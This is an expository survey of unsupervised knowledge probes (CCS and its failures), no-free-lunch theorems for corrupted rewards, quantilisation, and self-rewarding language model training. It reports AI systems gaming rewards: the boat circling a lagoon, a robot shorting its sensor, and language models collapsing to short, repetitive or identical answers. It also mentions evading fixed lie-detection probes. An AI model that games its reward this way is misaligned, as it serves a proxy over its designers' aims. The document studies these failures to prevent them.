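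The loss does not determine which of the probe's outputs means "yes", because swapping every answer leaves the probabilities just as consistent. Burns and colleagues reported results for the better of the two readings on each test set. They suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, identify the "yes" output without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so conjunctions should be true less often than single statements.

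### Any feature can be consistent

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Consider one probe that detects the correct answer and another that detects whether the question mentions an animal:

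| Question | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Animal probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero because, in every row, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The truth probe answers all four questions correctly, and the animal probe answers two correctly. All 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four questions have a loss of zero. For the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues typically used, the number of such assignments has 181 digits.

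A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value, on any set of questions, only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so its square stays the same. The original second term of the loss can change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this unintended imbalance. With their version the whole loss stays the same, so a designer can turn any probe into one that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers.

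The theorems show that the loss doesn't select the truth, but something else about the method could. A real probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability, so it may be unable to compute some properties. Training may also never reach most of the properties that the probe can compute.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method selects. They used it to train probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes now distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and these differed from the others only in their random starting values.

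In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt left out her opinion of the text being classified but described her as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while still classifying other topics well.

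These results varied between models and tasks. With a model further trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to state Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect. When the task was to name a text's topic, some methods kept finding the topic even after the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes the one the researcher wants.

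The researchers caution that the probes in the Alice experiments may have detected only whether the prompt contained the same word twice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive", rather than Alice's opinion as such. Either way, the probes satisfied the objective without measuring what the researchers had asked about.

The method also gave much the same answers as principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and uses no rule about truth. This suggests that the rule contributes little. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this more directly by training probes on each of the loss's two terms separately. On statements about cities, probes trained with the full loss averaged 99%. The second term alone gave 98%, and the first term alone, which requires the probabilities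 to add up to 1, gave 70%.

The second term matters because a probe can make the two probabilities add up to 1 by reading a direction in which the activations hardly vary, which keeps its output near 0.5. The second term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation. These often include the difference between true and false statements, since the researchers built the pairs to differ in that way, but they can also include the difference between "Banana" and "Shed".

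### Repairs

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model also represents combinations of features, which explains how a random word can affect the difference between two statements that both end with it. Suppose that, along one direction, the activations for "positive" exceed those for "negative" by 6 in prompts with "Banana" and by 2 in prompts with "Shed". Subtracting the overall average difference of 4 leaves 2 and −2, which perfectly separates the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

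Their repair first groups similar prompts and then subtracts a separate average within each group. In the example, this leaves 0 for both words. To avoid removing the truth as well, it groups the pairs by the average of their two statements, where the difference between true and false should cancel out. Tests with the model Mistral-7B gave these accuracies on film reviews:

| Distraction | Original method | After the repair | Trained with correct answers |
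| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues, and on three models they could not reproduce the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies. Their repair did not make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With the repair, accuracy on statements designed to exploit common misconceptions was 0.65 for a plain prompt and 0.76 for one that introduced a careful professor. Both figures were almost the same without it.

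Schouten and Bloem offer a different improvement. They look for directions in which the two statements of a pair are opposite relative to how much the activations vary, and calculate these directions exactly, so the result no longer depends on a random start. Their method is about as accurate as the original, and it also shows whether the pairs isolate a single feature. The pairs did not isolate one on the data sets where the original method did badly, such as one on whether one sentence follows from another, where it averaged 54%. Checking for this gives a user some warning before relying on the probe, but a single clear feature could still be the wrong one.

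Newer methods still have this problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several on political statements. All of them matched the correct labels for political leaning better than those for factual accuracy when the prompt asked for leaning, and all but one still did when it asked for factual accuracy. The exception, which combined many probes based on principal component analysis, matched factual accuracy better. Some of the methods that failed had been trained on easy examples with labels, so a few labels do not necessarily help.

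### Whose beliefs a probe finds

More rules of logic could exclude the random words. A probe that outputs "yes" for every question ending in "Banana" will often give contradictory answers to "A", "B" and "A and B". But the beliefs of a sensible person who is wrong about some facts may satisfy all the same rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to last, because a language model has to predict text by people of many cultures and political groups, and representing what each of them believes helps it do so.

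Collin Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can represent a belief separately from the truth. Its researchers studied false statements that people in some past era believed. The activation direction that distinguished these from other false statements was nearly perpendicular to the direction for truth. This supports the claim that models represent more than one kind of belief, but also suggests that a researcher who knows what to look for may be able to tell them apart. The researchers warn that their truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

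*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the concealed information test instead of using the rule about consistency. In that test, an examiner reads out several options and checks whether a suspect reacts differently to one of them. The method looks for the answer that a model recognises among the alternatives, without labels for which answers are true. Changing the activations in the direction it found changed the model's answer, which is better evidence that the model uses this direction than a correlation would be. However, someone with access to a model's internals can alter its activations to evade fixed probes.

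Labels do not remove the ambiguity if they come only from cases where the possible solutions agree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses research from 2024 on models that had learned to answer wrongly in certain contexts. When such a model answers truthfully, its output matches the correct answer, so a probe trained on those cases could be detecting either. In the contexts with wrong answers, probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output. Training with correct labels from those contexts separated the two, but someone had to know the right answers there.

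## Why a system without supervision cannot tell an exploit from a legitimate solution

Two designers could train the same agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's points as the reward, but want different things from it. One wants the boat to finish the race, while the other wants the highest possible score, however the boat gets it. The agent receives the same screens and points in both cases, so it learns to circle the lagoon in both. Circling is an exploit for the first designer and a legitimate solution for the second, but the agent observes nothing that would let it tell the two cases apart.

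The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system without supervision has no evidence except its data and its observed score.
2. Different intended aims can produce exactly the same evidence.
3. A system with the same evidence behaves in the same way.
4. Therefore, if two such aims require different behaviour, the system fails at least one of them.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Even if a program uses random numbers, the same evidence leads to the same probabilities, and the randomness does not make the program more likely to choose the right aim. The other two premises are more controversial, and stating the argument formally makes their assumptions easier to see.

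### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which measures what the designer wants. The agent receives only an observed reward, which a corruption function C calculates from the true one:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

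The corruption function can change the reward in one state and leave it unchanged in another. Corruption here includes a badly chosen objective as well as a broken sensor. In the boat race, the observed reward in the lagoon is high, but the true reward is 0.

An agent's regret in a given world is the true reward that the best policy for that world would collect, minus the true reward that the agent collects. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the worlds it might be in.

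One of the paper's examples is a house robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose that such a robot can stay at the desk, on the floor or in the shower, and observes rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The sensor may be working, or it may be reversing every reward:

| Where the robot stays | Observed reward | True reward, sensor working | True reward, sensor reversed | Regret, sensor working | Regret, sensor reversed |
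| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the robot stays in the shower, it loses nothing with a working sensor and 0.8 per step with a reversed one. The floor is the best fixed choice, with a loss of 0.4 per step in either case. Alternating between the desk and the shower gives the same average loss. Trying each place first doesn't help, because the robot gets the same three numbers whether the sensor works or is reversed.

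### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They assume that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Take any world, and construct a partner world in which the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the partner world is

C′_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)),

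which is the same as in the original world. The corruption in the partner world hides the reversal.

Since the observations match, any policy visits the same states equally often in both worlds. At each step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a policy with an expected total reward of G over t steps in the original world has an expected total of t − G in the partner world.

Let M be the most true reward that any policy can expect in the original world, and m the least. The policy that does worst there does best in the partner world, where it collects t − m. The policy's regrets in the two worlds are therefore M − G and (t − m) − (t − G), and their sum is

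(M − G) + (G − m) = M − m.

At least one of the two regrets must be (M − m)/2 or more. If the original world is the one where M − m is largest, this gap is the regret of the worst policy in the worst world. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the gap. In the robot example, the gap is 0.8 per step, and the best choice has a worst-case regret of 0.4 per step.

This is called a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results in which David Wolpert and William Macready showed that no optimisation method is better than the others across all possible problems.

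Half is only a lower limit on the worst-case regret, which can be higher. If the desk, floor and shower could each have any true reward, a robot that always stayed on the floor would risk a regret of 1, because the true reward might be 0 on the floor and 1 in the shower. Its best option would be to pick one of the three places at random. It would then risk a regret of 2/3, because the true reward might be 1 in one place and 0 in the other two. This fits the paper's summary that, without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

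*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem by pairing a reward function with its negative. In one example, only one of two states has any value and the agent doesn't know which. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value. Locatello and colleagues' theorem about hidden factors has the same form. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same reasoning to testing language models, since models with different aims can behave identically in a test.

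### Worst cases and likely cases

These theorems concern what a system can guarantee and do not show that exploits are likely. Few people would expect a sensor to reverse every reward. If that happened in one world in 100, a robot that stayed in the shower would have an average regret of just 0.008 per step.

A system without supervision can still find the intended solution. If the sensor works, the robot in the shower has found it. A program that learns Go by trying to win has an objective that matches its designer's aim, so it does well by relying on its score. But the robot would have the same observations, and the same reasons for confidence, if the sensor were reversed. It can't use its own rewards to estimate how often such rewards are wrong, so the figure of one in 100 would have to come from another source.

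### When only a few rewards are wrong

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that the theorem allows far too many kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues agree that their result "is not surprising", because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They conclude that researchers should state precisely what connection they assume between the two.

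Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have made some states safe, such as those in a laboratory, and that at most a certain number of the others are corrupt. To make the task easier, they also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They do not assume that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, because all their examples violate that assumption. In the shower, for instance, the observed reward is as high as possible while the true reward is small.

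An agent can still have almost the maximum regret. Suppose a robot can stay in any of ten rooms, which show rewards from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and it is told that at most two rooms are corrupt. After exploring them all, it settles in room 10. The rewards may all be correct, or the true rewards of rooms 1 and 10 may be swapped, so that room 10 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1. If they are swapped, the robot loses 0.9 per step, even though only two rooms are corrupt. With 100 rooms and a similar swap, it would lose 0.99.

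An agent can still fail this way if it treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as something to maximise. It might distrust room 10 and choose room 9, but in another permitted world, rooms 1 and 9 are the corrupt ones, and room 9 is worth only 0.1. Whichever room the agent prefers after seeing all the rewards, that room is nearly worthless in some permitted world. Everitt and colleagues prove this for almost any initial beliefs, except some that are so even that no room stands out.

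This is again a result about the worst case. If two of the ten rooms were chosen at random to be corrupt, room 10 would be one of them only 20% of the time. But a search selects for high scores, so it will find the kind of corrupt state that shows a high reward.

### Finding false rewards by their shape

Stronger assumptions can solve the problem. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, and that states with false rewards break this rule more than other states do.

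A test of the idea used a grid of 25 squares. The true reward was 10 at the goal in one corner and fell gradually to 6 at the far edges. Two other corners showed 11, though their true reward was 6. Each of these corners was next to a square worth 7, and neighbouring squares should differ by at most 1, so the algorithm marked the corners as corrupt. It then replaced each false reward with the lowest value consistent with the trusted squares, which was 6, the correct value.

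An ordinary agent went straight to a false corner, averaging an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. With the algorithm, the agent's average true reward rose to 64, matching an agent that could see the true rewards. Training took about 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 for the agent that saw the true rewards. The algorithm also worked on a second grid where the best route passed through corrupt squares, although the proof does not cover that case.

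The agent succeeded without a person checking its solutions, but people had told it how to measure distance. Mancuso and colleagues note that the distance measure must fit the reward, so if all the rewards are doubled, the distances must be doubled too. They suggest that future work could learn the measure from data.

The assumption will also be wrong in some environments. If the reward rises gradually towards an exploit, the algorithm will miss it because no state stands out. The algorithm will also mistake an excellent state for a corrupt one if the states around it are poor.

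Everitt and colleagues also consider the assumption that the agent can learn about a state's reward while in other states, which lets it cross-check its observations. Some forms of human supervision make this possible.

### What a preference for simplicity adds

Premise 1 leaves out the system's inductive bias. The robot's observations fit a reversed sensor and a working sensor equally well, but a robot with the right bias would guess correctly which one it has.

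One of the no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning covers every possible way to label a set of examples with two labels. Averaged over all of these labellings, every learner labels 50% of unseen examples correctly, no better than guessing. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all of these labellings are random noise, which real data hardly ever resemble.

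Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a string of data is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Short programs are scarce, so at most about one string in a million can be compressed by 21 bits or more. Real data sets can be compressed much more than that. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that simple rules could generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights. Networks designed for images could also learn from tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, after researchers rearranged the tables into pictures.

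This is a good reply to the claim that learning from data is impossible, but it helps less with telling an exploit from a legitimate solution. A preference for simplicity counts slightly against the reversed sensor, because describing that world takes an extra step. But it also favours treating the observed reward as the designer's aim, which is how the boat ended up in the lagoon. "The designer wants points" is a simpler explanation of the game's rewards than "the designer wants to win the race and chose points as a substitute".

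### Inferring aims from behaviour

A system could instead try to infer the designer's aim from people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a similar problem arises. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. Because people make systematic mistakes, the observer has to infer both.

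Suppose someone orders tea every day in a café that also sells coffee. They may want tea and choose well, want coffee but always choose what they want least, or want nothing in particular and order tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule any of them out. The half-regret theorem applies to an agent that tries to serve this person.

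Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not solve this problem. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the length of the description. They also argue that the habit explanation is about as short as possible, while a realistic account of human wants and mistakes is long.

The second part of this argument is weaker than the first. People are complicated, so their behaviour also takes a long description, and a realistic account of what they want may be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann state their view as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, such as the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple account of what people want.

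Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit in an explanation's length halves its probability, so an explanation only ten bits longer than another is about 1,000 times less likely. The prior may therefore give one explanation a higher probability than its reverse, but nothing in the theory guarantees that the more probable one is right.

In practice, people often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observed behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

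### Who supplies the prior knowledge

Premise 1 should therefore say that the system's evidence consists of its data, its observed score and whatever bias or knowledge it starts with. The argument still applies to any aims that fit all of this evidence, but there may be far fewer such aims.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that many standard learning algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model that represents a bias. We can justify such an algorithm only relative to the model we give it. For exploits, this means a system can be right to reject a high score if its model of the designer's aim is right, but it can't use the score to confirm that model.

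Designers supply some of this knowledge deliberately, as Mancuso and colleagues did with their distance measure. Some comes from the people who wrote the training data, and a language model may learn a great deal about human aims this way. Other biases, such as an untrained network's tendency towards simple sequences, come from the network's design and have no particular connection with what its user wants, so they would favour the intended solution only by luck.

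### Choosing at random among good options

A system that can't identify which high scores are false may still be able to limit the damage. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method called quantilisation. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

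A quantiliser that uses the top 10% takes any given action at most ten times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is also at most ten times as high, however misleading the scores are. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. If a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, a top-1% quantiliser would do it at most once in 100, whereas a system that always takes the highest-scoring action might do it every time.

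Consider again the search in which one candidate in 10,000 was an exploit with a score of 20 and a true value of −10. Choosing at random from the top of a very large pool gives these results:

| Share of candidates to choose from | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | −10 |

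The top 1% does best here, but choosing the share well requires some idea of how common exploits are.

### A limit on regret

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent explores every state, keeps those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. Let f be the share of states that are corrupt. If high rewards are common enough, at least a share 1 − δ of all states will reach the threshold. At worst, all the corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

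δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This is highest when δ = 1 − √f, which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Agents that settled on a single favourite state could have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. But the limit weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common, rising to 0.53 when 10% of the states are corrupt and 0.75 when 25% are.

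Everitt and colleagues explain that random choice helps because, in cases such as the shower and the lagoon, the corrupt states are the ones a score-maximising agent prefers. It wouldn't help if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

The result of choosing at random also depends on what the agent is choosing between. Suppose one button leads to an uncorrupted state worth slightly less than 1, and 99 buttons lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An agent that presses a button at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. If it picks one of the two states at random instead, it has an even chance of ending up in either. Similarly, if an agent steering a boat picks at random from thousands of high-scoring routes, most of those routes may be slightly different ways to circle the lagoon.

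For tasks where the agent can't stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states. Its regret bound is often much weaker, and they call it impractical because it must estimate the value of every policy.

### The simulations

Everitt and colleagues also simulated agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward, along with what a fair draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would give:

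| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with more random choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Fair draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Standard Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilisers came close to the fair draw. With one goal tile they fell short of it, and at δ = 0.8 the quantiliser did hardly better than Q-learning. The formula gives this threshold when one tile in 25 is corrupt. The theorem would then guarantee an average of at least 0.64, but it assumes that high rewards are common, and most tiles on this grid were worth only 0.1.

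Individual runs also differed widely from the averages. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.32. A quantiliser doesn't learn which tile is corrupt, so if it picks that one, it stays there.

### When caution is worse than imitation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. He divides what the designer wants into the stated score and a hidden part that the score leaves out, and assumes that human demonstrations are not too bad on the hidden part. If the hidden part can only make an action worse than its score, quantilisation gives the best possible guarantee. If it can make actions better or worse without limit, only copying the demonstrations has any guarantee, because the hidden benefits of some human actions may make up for the hidden harm of others, and a quantiliser might drop the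 beneficial ones if they have low scores.

Carey tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately poor rewards. In one, the agent was supposed to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. An agent that maximised this reward leaned over and fell. The quantilisers beat the maximising agents in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantiliser that copied only the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only game for which quantilisation had a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an ideal quantiliser, while Carey's learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

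Quantilisation also has trouble with repeated choices, a weakness Taylor had already noted. A 1% risk of disaster on each choice becomes a 63% risk over 100 independent choices.

### Caution when choosing among outputs

Similar methods are now used with language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate several and return the one that a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated this with scores that were wrong only for the top 5% of answers. Always choosing the highest-scoring answer eventually made the results worse as the number of answers grew. A hedged choice did about 10% better once there were around 50 answers.

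Hedging has a smaller benefit for robots that choose among possible movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had a model generate 75 candidates at a time and spread the choice over several high scorers. No single degree of hedging was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

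*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large enough for unusual ones to keep their adjusted scores from exceeding their true quality. No one can tell from the scores whether the penalty meets both conditions.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts all their planning and not only the harmful part.

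*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can identify the rotten one, but somebody has to know that most of the heap is good. The essay asks where such trusted distributions come from. In Carey's experiments, people supplied them. Carey played one of the games by hand 901 times, and he and a student volunteer spent about four hours recording demonstrations for the hopping robot.

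## Agreement and confidence as substitutes for human judgement

Demonstrations like Carey's take time, and for some tasks nobody can provide them. Researchers have therefore tried to train language models on rewards computed from the models' own outputs. For example, a model may be asked the same mathematics question 16 times and answer 42 in nine of them. Training can then reward those nine answers because they agree, as though someone had confirmed that 42 is right.

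People also learn from their own guesses. Bröker, Holt and colleagues argue in *Demystifying unsupervised learning* that people who get no feedback strengthen whatever they already predict. Someone who tells sheep from goats by their wool becomes surer that a woolly goat is a sheep, while someone who looks at the tail, which goats raise and sheep can't lift, becomes surer of the right answer. Practice without feedback therefore helps people whose predictions are mostly right, but has no effect on others or makes them worse.

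### Rewards from a model's own outputs

The majority-vote reward treats the most common answer as the right one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop. The model generates several answers to each question, a program finds the most common one, and each answer y receives

r(y) = 1 if y is the most common answer, and r(y) = 0 otherwise.

Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model then generates the next set of answers. Earlier research found that the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer. The loop should help as long as this remains true.

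Confidence rewards need only one answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_T be the probabilities of the T tokens it wrote. Three of the rewards that He and colleagues compare are:

- Probability: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T
- Trajectory-level entropy: (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T
- Token-level entropy: −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)/T

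Here Hₜ is the entropy of the model's choice at position t, which is −Σ p log p over all the tokens it could have written there. It is zero when one token is certain and large when many are about equally likely. A fourth reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal across all tokens. For a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability reward is 0.72 and the trajectory-level entropy reward is about −0.16.

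These rewards all assume that agreement or confidence goes with correctness. This is reasonable, since a student who gets the same result three times is more likely to be right than one who gets three different results. But none of the formulas includes the correct answer, so the rewards are only proxies for correctness. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets the full majority-vote reward, just like a model that always answers correctly. In practice this favours consistent wrong answers, because a model that can't solve a problem can still learn to answer it the same way every time.

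### Sharpening

He and colleagues worked out what majority-vote training does to the answers to a single question. Such training often subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The most common answer has r = 1 and the others have r = 0. If its share is p, its new share is

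p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but the model's most common answer is 15:

| Round | Share answering 15 | Share answering 12 | Share giving other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The numbers would be the same if 15 were right. They are upper limits on the most common answer's share, because real training takes only one step towards the best compromise in each round. He et al. call this effect sharpening. They prove that the share approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and its share keeps rising. The increases must also not shrink too quickly, since a share could keep rising without ever passing 0.9.

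*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result and concludes that reward hacking will occur if the most likely answer is wrong. Confidence rewards also sharpen answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that maximising the token-level entropy reward is the same as minimising the entropy of the model's outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, the trajectory-level entropy and self-certainty rewards also reduce this entropy.

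To see sharpening on real problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the two cases that improved, the sampled answer with the highest reward was usually right.

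### Early gains and later collapse

On a large set of problems, the same kind of training produces real gains before it fails. He and colleagues trained the model on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as the reward and once with the true answers. They tested it on problems from AIME and AMC, two American competitions. At first the votes worked at least as well as the true answers. Later the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as Goodhart's law would predict.

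He and colleagues then varied four settings, including the strength of the penalty and the number of answers per question, across five rewards. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Zhang and colleagues saw a quicker decline with confidence rewards. They trained three Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, and accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then eventually fell below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as putting the answer in the required format, and the models' reasoning improved only a little. As training continued, they used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step. One model that was specialised in mathematics kept improving,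 and models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

This raises the question of how much of the gain is only better formatting. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, tested this with a model that wrote its own questions as well as answering them. They compared the majority-vote reward with a reward for correct formatting alone:

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Majority-vote reward |
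| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

In multiplication, the votes added far more than the format reward. For linear equations, the format reward alone produced about 70% of the gain. Chen and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached within 100 steps, but finding the best step requires the true answers, so a system without them couldn't determine when to stop.

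An example from Chen and colleagues shows how an error could spread. A model asked to calculate 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 truncated the quotient from 3.69 to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If most of its attempts made the same mistake, majority voting would reward the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for consistent errors like this "there is no mechanism for correction without external guidance".

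### Short, repetitive and identical answers

He and colleagues found that the form of the collapse depends on the reward formula. The probability reward led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003. The model can therefore increase its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

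The two entropy rewards led to repetition instead. They average over the tokens, so ending an answer with a long stretch of predictable text raises its score, and repeated text is very predictable. For example, an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has an average log probability of −0.22. Adding 180 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.999 each raises the average to −0.02.

He and colleagues suggest that using the average log probability would probably remove the bias towards short answers. But that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, one of the two rewards that led to repetition, so using it would introduce that exploit.

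Self-certainty and majority voting held up better, and neither collapsed within one pass through the problems. Majority voting compares only the final answers, so a model earns no reward just for writing short or repetitive text. It can instead exploit the reward by converging towards a single output, which maximises the agreement among its answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. The model improved for a while, then collapsed in this way after 500 steps.

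A model in this state has almost no way to recover. Common training methods compare the reward for each answer with the average reward for all the answers to the same question. If all the answers are the same, each earns 1, the average is also 1, and the difference is zero, so the reward no longer changes the model.

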